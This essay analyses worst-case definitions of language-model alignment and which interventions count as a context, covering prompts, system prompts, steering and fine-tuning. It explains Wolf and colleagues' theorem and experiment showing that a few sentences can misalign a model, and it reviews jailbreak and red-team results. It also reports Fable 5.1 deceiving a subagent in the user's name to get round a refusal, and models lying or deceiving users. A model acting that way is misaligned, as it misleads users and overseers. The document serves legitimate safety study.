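# Which interventions count as a context in worst-case definitions of AI model alignment

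## What does it mean to say that a model is aligned in every context?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer first trains it on an enormous collection of writing, then to follow instructions and refuse requests that break the developer's safety rules. People usually call the resulting model aligned if it behaves in line with a chosen set of norms. This leaves open which norms to choose and whether a language model has values of its own. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, avoids the second question by framing alignment in strictly behavioural terms, considering only the model's outputs and not beliefs or intentions.

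Worst-case definitions of alignment are also behavioural, but they require a model to behave acceptably in every context, so good behaviour in nearly all contexts does not make up for bad behaviour in one. Whether a model meets such a definition therefore depends on what counts as a context. A user can reword a question. A company that builds a product on the model can change instructions that the user never sees. Someone with their own copy of the model can alter its internal calculations while it runs, or retrain it. If all of these count, there may never be an aligned model, and the term would be of little use. But a definition that counts only polite questions could classify a model as aligned even though any determined user can get it to cause harm.

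### One request from start to finish

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot on another company's language model, and a customer asks about a late parcel. The shop's software sends the model a list of messages, each marked with a role. The first is the system prompt, which contains instructions that the operator (here the shop) wrote before the conversation started, such as what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what to refuse. The customer's and assistant's earlier turns follow, and the new question, the user turn, comes last.

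The model retains nothing from one request to the next, so the caller has to resend the whole conversation history each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the API (the interface through which other software calls the model) as stateless by default. The caller can also make up earlier assistant messages instead of sending ones Claude wrote.

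On the provider's servers, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers called its embedding vector, so the text becomes a sequence of vectors, one per token. The model then defines a probability distribution over the next token given all the tokens before it, as *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out formally.

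The model computes the probabilities from the vectors in a series of layers. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes each layer as updating a running vector for every token position, known as the residual stream, through two operations: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations.

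Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. When the model computes the tenth word of its reply, the first nine are part of the input, in the same form as the customer's question.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training has set, and they determine how each layer transforms its vectors. They do not change while the model responds to a request, and Millière describes them as frozen after training unless someone trains the model further. So two requests to the same model differ in their text, in the activations that the text produces, and in the random sampling of the output.

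### Five places to intervene

A person can step into this process at the user's text, the system prompt, the reply, the activations or the weights.

Anyone who can open the chat window controls the user's text. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, also uses the user role as a catch-all for other data sent to the model. The user's text can also include a pasted email, whose author may not be part of the conversation.

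The system prompt belongs to the operator. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the model treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the operator, and follows the system message when the two conflict. (Newer Claude models also accept system messages partway through a conversation.) OpenAI reserves "system" messages for itself and gives its API customers "developer" messages, which serve as the operator's system prompt. In its own chat apps, the model's developer is the operator. For example, Anthropic's *System prompts* describes a prompt that supplies the current date and encourages certain formatting habits. Members of the public can write these prompts too, since a private person with an API account is both operator and user, and OpenAI notes that the assistant cannot know whether a separate end user exists.

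A caller can sometimes write the opening words of a model's reply. This text, called a prefill, goes in an assistant message at the very end of the message list, and the model continues from it. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the caller opens the reply to a multiple-choice question with "The answer is (" so that the model goes straight to the letter. Claude 4.5 and earlier models accept prefills, and all other Claude models return an error. Callers can still insert invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation, which are not prefills, but some newer models restrict edits to earlier content. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reject a request if the caller has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn.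 Anthropic explains that the request will go through if the caller drops the reasoning blocks, but the model then works without them.

Changing the activations takes control of the software that runs the model, and a customer who can only send messages doesn't have it. In activation steering, someone adds a vector to the activations while the model is working and leaves the weights alone. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks the method into three steps: pick a concept, compute a vector that captures it, and add the vector at chosen layers during generation. The vector usually comes from a contrast. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of examples, say truthful and deceptive ones, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts. If h is the activation at some position and d is the resulting direction, the steered activation is

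h + αd,

where the number α sets how hard to push. The remaining layers carry on from the altered vector, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, and so the probabilities for the next token change. Some writers use "steering" loosely for prompting as well. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reserves it for vectors injected at run time, which is the more useful sense, since prompting has a name already.

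Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later request. The developer can always fine-tune a model, and customers sometimes can through a service in which they supply the data and the provider does the training. OpenAI is winding down its service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and that the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

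Tampering means changing a model's activations or weights rather than its input text. The barriers to tampering exist only while a model stays on its developer's servers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can intervene at all five places.

### The definition in symbols

Because software draws the reply at random, the same context can yield a good answer on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. The natural measure is a probability. Write r(M, c) for the misbehaviour rate of model M in context c, meaning the probability that the output M produces there is unacceptable, by whatever standard of acceptability one has adopted. Let the context class C be the set of contexts that the definition ranges over. Then:

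*Model M is aligned relative to context class C at level e if, for every c in C, r(M, c) ≤ e.*

The level e is the highest tolerable misbehaviour rate. It can't sensibly be zero, because a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability. Under plain sampling, every unacceptable sentence therefore has some chance of following every input, so no model could meet a limit of zero, even on a harmless input like "good morning". A small e doesn't guarantee safety at scale either, since a model exactly at a limit of one in a million would still misbehave about a hundred times in a hundred million requests.

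For the schema to cover all five interventions, c has to include more than text. One can treat it as a bundle of the whole input text (including any system prompt and prefill), a change to the activations, and a change to the weights. In an ordinary conversation, both changes are zero. It is slightly odd to call a bundle with altered weights a context for M, since the model that produces the output isn't quite M. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* describes the procedure as creating "a new model".

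Earlier proposals are special cases of the schema. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, call a model prompt-misalignable if some text prompt can lower its expected behaviour score to a chosen negative value, or arbitrarily close to it. This is roughly a failure of the schema with C set to all prompts. The essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* uses the same two variables informally. It treats jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) as evidence of misalignment, and then asks "in what contexts is it misaligned to what degree?"

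Now let W(M, C) be the highest misbehaviour rate that M has anywhere in C. (Strictly it is the supremum, since C may be infinite and the rates may creep up on a value that no single context reaches.) M passes exactly when W(M, C) ≤ e. Enlarge the class from C to some D that contains everything in C and more besides. Every context that counted against M before still counts, so

W(M, D) ≥ W(M, C).

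Adding contexts to the class can never help a model pass, because it can't lower the worst-case rate. The rate rises if the model misbehaves more often in a new context than in the worst of the old ones, and otherwise stays the same. An average can fall, however. Adding a thousand easy questions to a test lowers the average misbehaviour rate but leaves the worst-case rate unchanged.

### Two strengths of the triviality objection

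Broadening the class of contexts can only raise a model's worst-case rate of bad behaviour or leave it unchanged, so a sufficiently broad class may put every model at or near the maximum of 1. This worry underlies a comment on *Eliciting bad contexts*, an AI Alignment Forum post that proposed looking for the inputs on which an apparently well-behaved model would turn malicious. The commenter replied that enough optimisation over the input can make any language model say whatever one wants, so a definition that forbids even "a single context" with bad behaviour "seems meaningless".

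The triviality objection is that a worst-case definition does not distinguish between models. The weaker version claims that no model passes, so W(M, C) is above e for every M. The stronger version claims that all models score alike, so W(M, C) is the same number for every M, presumably 1 or close to it. The following invented figures illustrate the difference for two models, a limit e of 0.01, and three classes, each containing the one before.

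| Context class | Worst-case rate of model A | Worst-case rate of model B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0.002 | 0.05 | A passes, B fails |
| Any user prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 | Neither passes, A scores better |
| Any user prompt and any change to the weights | 1 | 1 | A tie |

If any user prompt counts as a context, no model passes, but the scores are still useful for comparison. A buyer can use them to choose between models A and B, and a developer can check whether this year's model beats last year's. Anyone who wants a pass mark can raise e to 0.5. If weight changes also count, these comparisons are no longer possible, because A and B either both pass or both fail at any limit. Only the stronger form of the objection would therefore defeat a worst-case definition. It is provably correct for at least one class of interventions, since someone free to set every weight can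 turn any model into any other with the same architecture.

Broadening the class of interventions that count as contexts can also reverse a ranking of models, even if the class doesn't include every possible intervention. If model A resists prompts well and model B resists tampering well, A looks better when only prompts count, but B looks better once tampering counts too.

A test can still be worth keeping even if every model fails it. Engineers measure real engines against a perfectly efficient one, though no one has ever built one. A worst-case standard is particularly useful when someone is looking for weak spots. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, another Alignment Forum post, compares this to cryptography, where researchers in a certain sense make worst-case assumptions, and links it to wanting solutions that don't depend on assumptions that might fail. The post gives less support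 to worst-case thinking when there is no adversary. Training is not an adversary, so if a few of the models it could produce are dangerous, what matters is how common they are. The same reasoning applies to contexts. A bad context that users would encounter by accident once in a billion years matters much more if an attacker can find it.

A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* was more sceptical of the approach. The commenter expected that most worst-case assumptions would make the problem entirely impossible, and that the techniques then available could not make language models fully robust to adversarial input. This is the weaker form of the objection, a practical judgement about where to spend effort, and it has some force. An unreachable ideal is worth pursuing only if partial progress towards it improves the score, which is true under the weaker form of the objection but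 not the stronger.

The other response is to narrow the class of contexts. In the discussion of *Eliciting bad contexts*, someone replying to the complaint agreed that the problem was real and looked for a definition under which the AI is unlikely to go badly wrong "of its own accord" when given inputs that nobody has designed to break it. They acknowledged that the definition still did not specify which inputs count.

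In ordinary usage, "context" means only a model's input, but that doesn't settle which interventions belong in C. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens included when sampling from a model, and lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among its parts. A prefill fits this definition because it consists of tokens that the model reads, but steering vectors and fine-tuning don't. People use worst-case definitions to find out something about a model, and if a steering vector would reveal it, engineers' usage is a poor reason to exclude steering vectors from C.

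## Is any model aligned if every user prompt counts?

The smallest class of contexts on the list contains only the prompts a user can type. Wolf and colleagues argue mathematically that no realistic model is aligned across even this class. If a model keeps any trace of a bad behaviour, which they define precisely, some prompt will bring that behaviour out, and a few sentences may be enough.

### A good component and a bad one

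Their framework, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for a given behaviour. For politeness, a gracious sentence might score 0.9 and an insult −0.9. A model's score is the average score of the sentences it could produce next, weighted by their probabilities. B(s) is this expected score given a prompt s.

Wolf and colleagues then treat the unprompted model P, which is a probability distribution over texts, as a mixture of two others:

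P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ (unrelated to the α that sets the strength of a steering vector). The idea is that the training text came from many sources, some of them bad, so a model of it is something like a weighted sum of models of the separate sources. Those models can be sorted into an ill-behaved group and a well-behaved group. Safety training shrinks α. If P₋ scores −0.9, P₊ scores 0.9 and α is 1%, the whole model scores about 0.88 and looks fine in everyday use.

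For −1 ≤ γ < 0, a model is γ-prompt-misalignable if, for every ε > 0, there is a prompt s with B(s) < γ + ε. If γ = −0.8, for example, some prompt takes the score below −0.7, some prompt takes it below −0.79, and so on.

These scores imply minimum misbehaviour rates. If a sentence is unacceptable when its score is negative, and no sentence scores below −1, then a model with an expected score of −0.7 must produce an unacceptable sentence at least 70% of the time. A γ-prompt-misalignable model therefore has a worst-case rate W of at least |γ| over the class of all prompts, and it fails at any limit e below |γ|.

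### How a prompt shifts the weight

The weight α describes the model before it has read anything. A prompt changes how much each component contributes to the next sentence, and the change follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence. In odds form, the reweighting that Wolf and colleagues derive is

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s),

where P₋(s) and P₊(s) are the probabilities that each component gives to the prompt itself. Suppose α is one in a million and every sentence of the prompt is a thousand times more probable under P₋ than under P₊. After one sentence the odds are one to a thousand. After two they are even, and after three they are a thousand to one, so the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would. Something similar happens to a person who opens a book at random. They expect ordinary prose, but after three lines of abuse they expect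 a fourth.

How quickly this happens depends on how different the two components are. Wolf and colleagues measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence when it is sampled from P₋. They call P₋ β-distinguishable from P₊ if this average stays above β however many sentences have come before. Each sentence sampled from P₋ then, roughly, multiplies the odds by at least exp(β).

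Their Theorem 1 covers any behaviour for which the model has an ill-behaved component with weight α > 0, an expected score of at most γ after every prompt, and β-distinguishability from the rest. Such a model is γ-prompt-misalignable, and the prompt needs no more than

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, using natural logarithms.

In the proof, P₋ writes n sentences. The average of log(P₋/P₊) over everything it might write is more than βn, so log(P₋/P₊) must exceed βn for at least one text, which is used as the prompt. Wolf and colleagues then show that the whole model's expected score after a prompt s differs from that of P₋ by at most 2(1 − α)/α × P₊(s)/P₋(s). Once the prompt is long enough to bring P₊(s)/P₋(s) down to αε/4, the difference is less than ε. Since P₋ never scores above γ, the model scores below γ + ε. Setting exp(−βn) equal to αε/4 and solving for n gives the formula.

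Safety training adds very little to the required prompt length because α enters the formula only through a logarithm. Making α a million times smaller adds 13.8 to the bracket, which is 2.8 more sentences if β is 5 and 0.7 of a sentence if β is 20. Based on experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, combining the endpoints of those ranges gives the following lengths.

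| log 1/α | Weight α of the bad component | β | Prompt length in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 1 in 66 million | 20 | 1.1 |
| 18 | about 1 in 66 million | 5 | 4.3 |
| 30 | about 1 in 11 trillion | 20 | 1.7 |
| 30 | about 1 in 11 trillion | 5 | 6.7 |

The obvious countermeasures lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't prevent the attack. If the operator samples n replies and sends only the best-behaved one, the bound on prompt length grows by (log n)/β, so at β = 5 a thousand replies add 1.4 sentences. A protective system prompt also makes the attacker write more. In a long conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for P₊, which the user has to outweigh. In an example from Wolf and colleagues, a user bluntly asks for a racist remark, and the model's refusal becomes part of the input for its next reply, which makes another refusal more likely.

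### The test on Llama 2

P₋ can't be extracted directly from a language model, so Wolf and colleagues used a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters, to behave badly on one trait at a time. The main results concern agreeableness, and an appendix repeats the work for anti-immigration statements. The unaltered chat model, which already behaved well, stood in for P₊. Comparing the two models gave a β of about 20.

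Then they had the bad copy write prompts and fed these to the ordinary chat model one sentence at a time. With each sentence, the chat model's predictions moved closer to the copy's. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences put the turning point, log(1/α)/β, at about 3 sentences. At around that length, the chat model did start to show the bad behaviour in some replies, while in others it tried to avoid that behaviour.

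Such prompts also don't seem to be rare. Another theorem gives a length at which most texts sampled from P₋ will work, provided the evidence doesn't vary too much from one sentence to the next. With the Llama estimates, a little over five sentences would be enough nine times out of ten.

I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers, and Wolf and colleagues call the fitted values approximations. The experiment uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as the bad component, but such a copy is not a component of the original model. The chat model also serves as the good component in the first test and as the whole mixture in the second, and its distance from the bad copy persists in the first but shrinks in the second. Disagreeableness is also very different from help with a weapon. The experiment does support the mechanism, because sentences, rather than pages, of text that a badly behaved writer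 would produce moved a safety-trained model towards that writer's behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues also repeated the test on the pretrained model, before any safety training, and found that β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. In the table above, a model that went from the second row to the third would misbehave far less often when left alone, but the guaranteed prompt length would fall from 4.3 sentences to 1.7.

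### What the theorem takes for granted

The condition that α is above zero requires much more than a nonzero probability for every sentence, which a softmax already guarantees. Imagine a model that ignores its input and picks each sentence independently, with a one-in-a-million chance of a bad one. Every bad text is possible, but a run of n bad sentences has a probability of one in a million to the power n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. No ill-behaved component keeps a fixed share of the probability however long the text gets, so α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. It shouldn't apply, because the chance of a bad sentence is one in a million in every context. The theorem applies only to models with a bad *source*, a way of writing that continues once it has begun. Real models probably have many of these, since they learned from writers who kept writing in the same way.

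The bad component also has to stay bad after every possible prompt, including a plea to stop, and it has to remain distinguishable from P₊. The second condition is doubtful for long prompts. If P₊ is good at learning patterns, it will learn to predict what P₋ writes, and each further sentence will be weaker evidence for P₋. Wolf and colleagues note that the argument still holds if the divergence between the components shrinks slowly enough as the prompt grows, though the formula for the prompt length then changes.

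Their definition allows prompts of any finite length, but they point out that one could cap the length at the size of the model's context window. By the Llama estimates, the necessary prompts are only a handful of sentences long, so the cap would hardly matter unless the true lengths are far greater. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence the model writes. Getting one rude sentence out of a model is easier than getting twenty correct steps of a dangerous procedure, and for the longer task one would have to score whole outputs, with different values of α and β.

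Wolf and colleagues restrict the context class C to prompts. They write that once training is over, a model's behaviour "can only be affected via prompting". This is literally false, and they know it, since they mention methods that inject vectors into a model's hidden layers but set them aside. They also count any text that comes before the output as part of the prompt, without distinguishing roles such as system and user. A user of a chat app controls only the user turns, so C is somewhat wider than the class of user prompts, and the theorem alone doesn't show that the text that triggers misaligned behaviour can fit in those turns.

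### Why the weakness might be permanent

A theorem about mixtures doesn't explain why training hasn't removed the bad component. Millière argues that the weakness comes from in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model given three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth sentence in English, will translate the fourth.

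Some researchers have found that small networks learn from examples in their input by a process resembling training. The network treats the examples as a small data set, forms a temporary objective from them, and adjusts its predictions to fit. On this view, a prompt works like a short course of fine-tuning whose effects end with the conversation. Real fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, so one would expect a prompt to be able to do so too. Millière cites work in which a few harmful demonstrations in the prompt were enough.

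Many attacks contain no examples, only a story or a role for the model to play. To explain these, Millière suggests, more tentatively, that models learn to group the writers in their training data into rough personas, which a description in the prompt can evoke. These personas resemble the components Wolf and colleagues describe. Attackers can also exploit safety training, which teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms conflict, so an attacker can set up a situation in which refusing looks unkind.

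Millière concludes that the weakness is hard to remove without damaging what makes the models useful. The input-ignoring model from the last section is an example, since ignoring every prompt makes it both incorruptible and useless. But Millière concedes that the work on in-context learning rests mostly on toy models and simplifying assumptions. And even if a prompt is a kind of training, it doesn't follow that every lesson is equally easy to teach. A developer might make a model that learns French quickly but learns cruelty very slowly. How far developers can take this is an empirical question, and there is more evidence on it now than there was in 2023.

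### What the 2026 tests measured

Developers of frontier models publish robustness results for the model alone and for the finished product, but only the model-alone results bear directly on r(M, c). A product usually includes classifiers, separate programs that screen the exchange and can block it even when the model would have complied. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. A definition of model alignment must therefore classify both the same way, although an attacker would find Fable much harder to misuse.

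OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, on its own, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5%. Some of the gap may come from the choice of prompts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the fixed jailbreak tests use prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra hadn't just learned patterns in the prompts of the attackers used to produce its training data, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that wasn't used for that purpose.

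The system card also describes a test that comes closer to a worst-case definition. An automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts to its answers. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

If an attacker can make enough attempts, the measure gives nearly the same result for every model with a misbehaviour rate above zero, because each will eventually misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt succeeds independently, with a probability of 8.5% against Astra and 41% against Sol. The probability of at least one success is then 59% against Astra and over 99% against Sol after ten attempts, and over 99.9% against both after a hundred. The worst-case rate W doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time in its worst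 context, W is 0.01 however often anyone tries.

Even tests without an attacker can show that a model fails. Anthropic sends its models plainly harmful requests in seven languages across 16 policy areas, with no system prompt and none of the extra safeguards used in production. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless response rate of 96.34% for that model. The later card for Fable 5.1 reports rates for five models, from 94.67% for Fable 5.1 to 97.09% for Mythos 5. Because a maximum is never smaller than an average, W is at least about 5.3% for Fable 5.1 and 2.9% for Mythos 5 by Anthropic's own grading, and all five models fail at a limit of 1%. The grading is deliberately strict, and a different standard of acceptability would have given a different W. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, for example, came from conversations about illegal drugs in which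 the model refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details in the name of reducing harm.

Whole products resist attacks far better. In tests of Opus 5 with its safeguards on, the contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on a set of cyberattack tasks and completed one, using prompts specific to that task. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan had 150 attempts at each task and completed none. Against Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests over 74 hours and never got a working exploit from the model alone.

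The testers sometimes split a task into pieces that were each harmless and within Anthropic's policy. In four sessions, they ended up with an exploit after a weaker model had supplied the dangerous parts. This is a limit of both the definition and the product. If every reply is acceptable, the misbehaviour rate is low in every context, and the harm comes from what someone does with the replies afterwards.

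People can also disagree about whether an attack worked. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the earlier Claude Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

None of these clean results shows that a model or product passes. A successful attack establishes a lower bound on W, but a failed search shows very little about the prompts nobody tried. The same asymmetry applies to any definition that must hold in every case.

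OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. This counts against the strong version of Millière's trade-off, in which more robustness always means less usefulness. A milder version could still be true, in which developers can keep lowering the failure rate but can't bring it to zero in a model that learns from the text it is given. Safeguards can also make the product less useful, and OpenAI expected Astra's to interfere with some legitimate security work at launch.

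### Why the models don't tie

Strong evidence supports the weaker form of the triviality objection, which is that no model passes. Theorem 1 predicts that any model with a persistent bad component will fail, and the published averages already confirm that several leading models fail at a limit of 1%.

The stronger claim, that all models score alike, is false when the contexts are all user prompts. The model that ignores its input has a worst-case rate of one in a million over every prompt anyone could write, and a model that always gives the same polite refusal would do about as well. Both models pass the worst-case test, although they are useless.

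Useful models could still tie in principle. By Theorem 1, W is at least |γ|, so if every capable model contains a component with γ close to −1, they all have a W close to 1 over prompts of unlimited length. They would then differ in how long the worst-case prompt has to be and how hard it is to find, and on present evidence those differences are large. An attacker who is limited to typing gets much less out of Astra than out of Sol for the same number of attempts.

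## Should system prompts count?

A language model receives the system prompt as text in the same string as the conversation. Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish between roles, so it already covers system prompts. In the framework of Wolf and colleagues, a few sentences that the ill-behaved component would write have the same effect whether an operator or a user supplies them.

Another reason to include system prompts is practical. Nearly every deployed model has one, so "any user prompt" doesn't fully describe a context without also specifying the system prompt. The harmless response rates from the last section came from models with no system prompt, which is itself a choice of context, and an unusual one. When Anthropic tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its chat site, claude.ai, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, both in single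 questions and in longer conversations.

A definition can fix one system prompt and vary only the user's text, or it can vary both. Fixing the system prompt suits evaluations of a finished chatbot, but varying both is better for evaluating the model itself, because other operators will write system prompts that its developer has never seen.

### How much a protective system prompt helps

Suppose an operator writes a system prompt to keep the model well behaved. Theorem 2 of Wolf and colleagues shows that a user can still misalign the model, but needs a longer prompt. If the protective prompt s₀ has |s₀| sentences, the guaranteed length is that of Theorem 1 (with δ in place of ε) plus

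(β′/β)|s₀| + (σ/β)√(|s₀|/δ) + 1

sentences. The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, because the theorem treats s₀ as a random sample from the well-behaved component P₊.

The first term comes from updating the odds as before. Each protective sentence is evidence for P₊ and shifts the log-odds towards it by at most about β′ on average. Each attack sentence shifts them back by at least β, so cancelling one protective sentence takes up to β′/β attack sentences. The square-root term allows for protective prompts that happen to be unusually strong evidence, and σ² limits how much that evidence can vary per sentence. The extra 1 seems to account for an opening bad sentence, since the theorem assumes that the two components stay distinguishable only after text that ends with a bad sentence. It also assumes that P₊ is always less likely than P₋ to write a bad sentence.

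For Llama 2 13B chat and its disagreeable copy, Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 20, β′ at 30 and σ² at 50. This makes β′/β equal to 1.5 and σ/β about 0.35. With δ = 0.1, the formula gives these additions to the length in Theorem 1:

| Sentences in the protective prompt | Extra sentences that guarantee misalignment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 19.5 |
| 100 | 162 |

For long system prompts the addition is roughly proportional, at about one and a half sentences of attack for each sentence of protection. (Elsewhere in the same paper the suggested range for β′/β is 2 to 3, which would raise the figures.)

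These numbers are upper limits on what an attacker needs, and the attacker may need far less, so they don't give an operator a safety margin. In the Llama experiment, a protective prompt delayed misalignment by only about one sentence. That delay could still matter if the operator also caps the length of users' messages.

The proof also treats the operator's text the same as the user's, whereas developers train models to follow the system message when the two conflict. That training might lead a model to give a protective sentence in the system prompt more weight than a user's sentence, which would make a good operator's prompt harder to overcome. It could also make a bad operator's prompt more dangerous.

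### One reply in two buildings

A system prompt can change which behaviour is right, as well as what the model does. If a shop tells its chatbot to discuss only orders, the chatbot should decline to write a customer a poem, though the same refusal would be unhelpful in a general assistant. A definition can handle this by judging each reply in light of the operator's legitimate instructions. False information in a system prompt is harder to handle.

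Suppose staff in an office tower can message an assistant in an emergency. During a fire, the building manager adds a line to the system prompt saying that the north staircase is full of smoke and the south staircase is clear. Someone on the ninth floor asks which way to go, and the model tells them to take the south staircase. This is the right reply if the line is true.

In an otherwise identical tower, the south staircase could be the one full of smoke, and the manager could have written the same line out of malice. The model would receive the same text, compute the same probabilities and give the same reply, which would send the person into the smoke.

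The context c is the same in both towers, so the misbehaviour rate r(M, c) has only one value. Calling the reply acceptable in one tower and unacceptable in the other requires a rate r(M, c, w) that also depends on the state of the world w, which includes facts the model has no access to.

### Is a deceived model misaligned?

People don't usually blame someone for acting sensibly on false information. If a doctor prescribes a drug after a laboratory has swapped two patients' blood tests, the patient may be harmed, but the doctor's values and judgement may still be good. The equivalent standard for a model would count an output as unacceptable if a conscientious agent with the same information would not have produced it. By this standard, the manager was at fault in the second tower, not the model. The formula also no longer needs to include the state of the world, because the model has the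 same information in both towers.

This distinction may not matter to the person in the smoke-filled staircase or to a company deciding whether to install the assistant. They have good reason to want checks on who can edit the system prompt. But a better-aligned model couldn't have solved their problem, because nothing in the text distinguished the two towers.

A more serious worry is that this standard excuses too much. Many attempts to misuse a model start with a false claim, such as that the user is a police officer or that the operator has authorized all users to receive dangerous material. If models were excused whenever they accepted such a claim, hardly any jailbreak would be evidence of misalignment.

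But conscientious agents don't believe everything they read. Let p be the probability that a claim is true given the text, b the benefit of helping if it is true, and h the harm of helping if it is false. Measured against doing nothing, helping is worthwhile when

pb > (1 − p)h.

p has to exceed one half if the harm and the benefit are equal, and 99.99% if the harm is 10,000 times the benefit. The relevant p is the share of honest people among those who would send this exact text and request, which may be much lower than the share of honest operators overall. Adding convincing detail doesn't raise p much, because dishonest people can add it too.

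In the fire example, p is high and silence is dangerous, so the model should answer. If a request could help someone kill thousands of people, a system prompt alone could hardly make p high enough to justify answering, so the model should refuse no matter what the operator claims. A model that complies with such a request because of a false authorisation has been deceived, but it has also misbehaved.

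Models are often less able than people to check what they read. A pharmacist who doubts a prescription can call the doctor's office, but a model without tools has only the text. Even a model with tools can check little if whoever is lying to it also controls what the tools return.

The liar may also be another model. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which a subagent (an AI process that another one directs) refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review and did not want to confirm again. The user had typed only "post" and had not written the review. An automatic permission check blocked the command. Fable 5.1 was at fault regardless, but if the new subagent had posted the review, its own fault would have depended on whether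 it had reason to doubt the message.

### How Anthropic scores harmful system prompts

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a model less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, describes an automated audit from June 2026 that separates several of these failures. An investigator model ran two sessions for each of about 1,450 mostly handwritten scenarios. It could write Sonnet 5's system prompt, play the user and make up tool results. It could also rewind or restart, so one session might contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then gave each session a score of up to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions.

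One score measures cooperation with harmful instructions from the operator. Another measures cooperation with instructions to deceive the user, for example by claiming to be human when the user asks directly, or by promoting a product without revealing that the operator requested it. In these cases the operator may tell the model openly what they want, so ignorance doesn't excuse its cooperation. A third score measures credulity, which is whether the model treats an unverifiable claim of authority as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline.

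Sonnet 5 improved on most alignment measures but did slightly worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on harmful system prompts and instructions to deceive users. Anthropic says such behaviour was still rare. This is weak reassurance under a worst-case definition, because the published scores are averages over all sessions, and the judge scores nearly every session on every dimension, including sessions on unrelated subjects. Anthropic also warns that the absolute values are hard to interpret and mainly useful for comparing models.

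The same system card includes results from MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief when a user or a system prompt pressures it. Sonnet 5 lied on 3.1% of the 904 test prompts, compared with 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for the more capable Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 was therefore much more honest than Sonnet 4.6 under MASK's pressure, but slightly more prone to deceive users in the audit's scenarios.

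The September 2026 audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 was larger, with about 4,100 sessions drawn from about 2,100 scenarios. Anthropic found that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked for statements it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. Whether that counts as misbehaviour depends on what the standard allows operators to ask for. A company might reasonably want its assistant to play a fictional character, but a false statement about a refund could cost a customer money.

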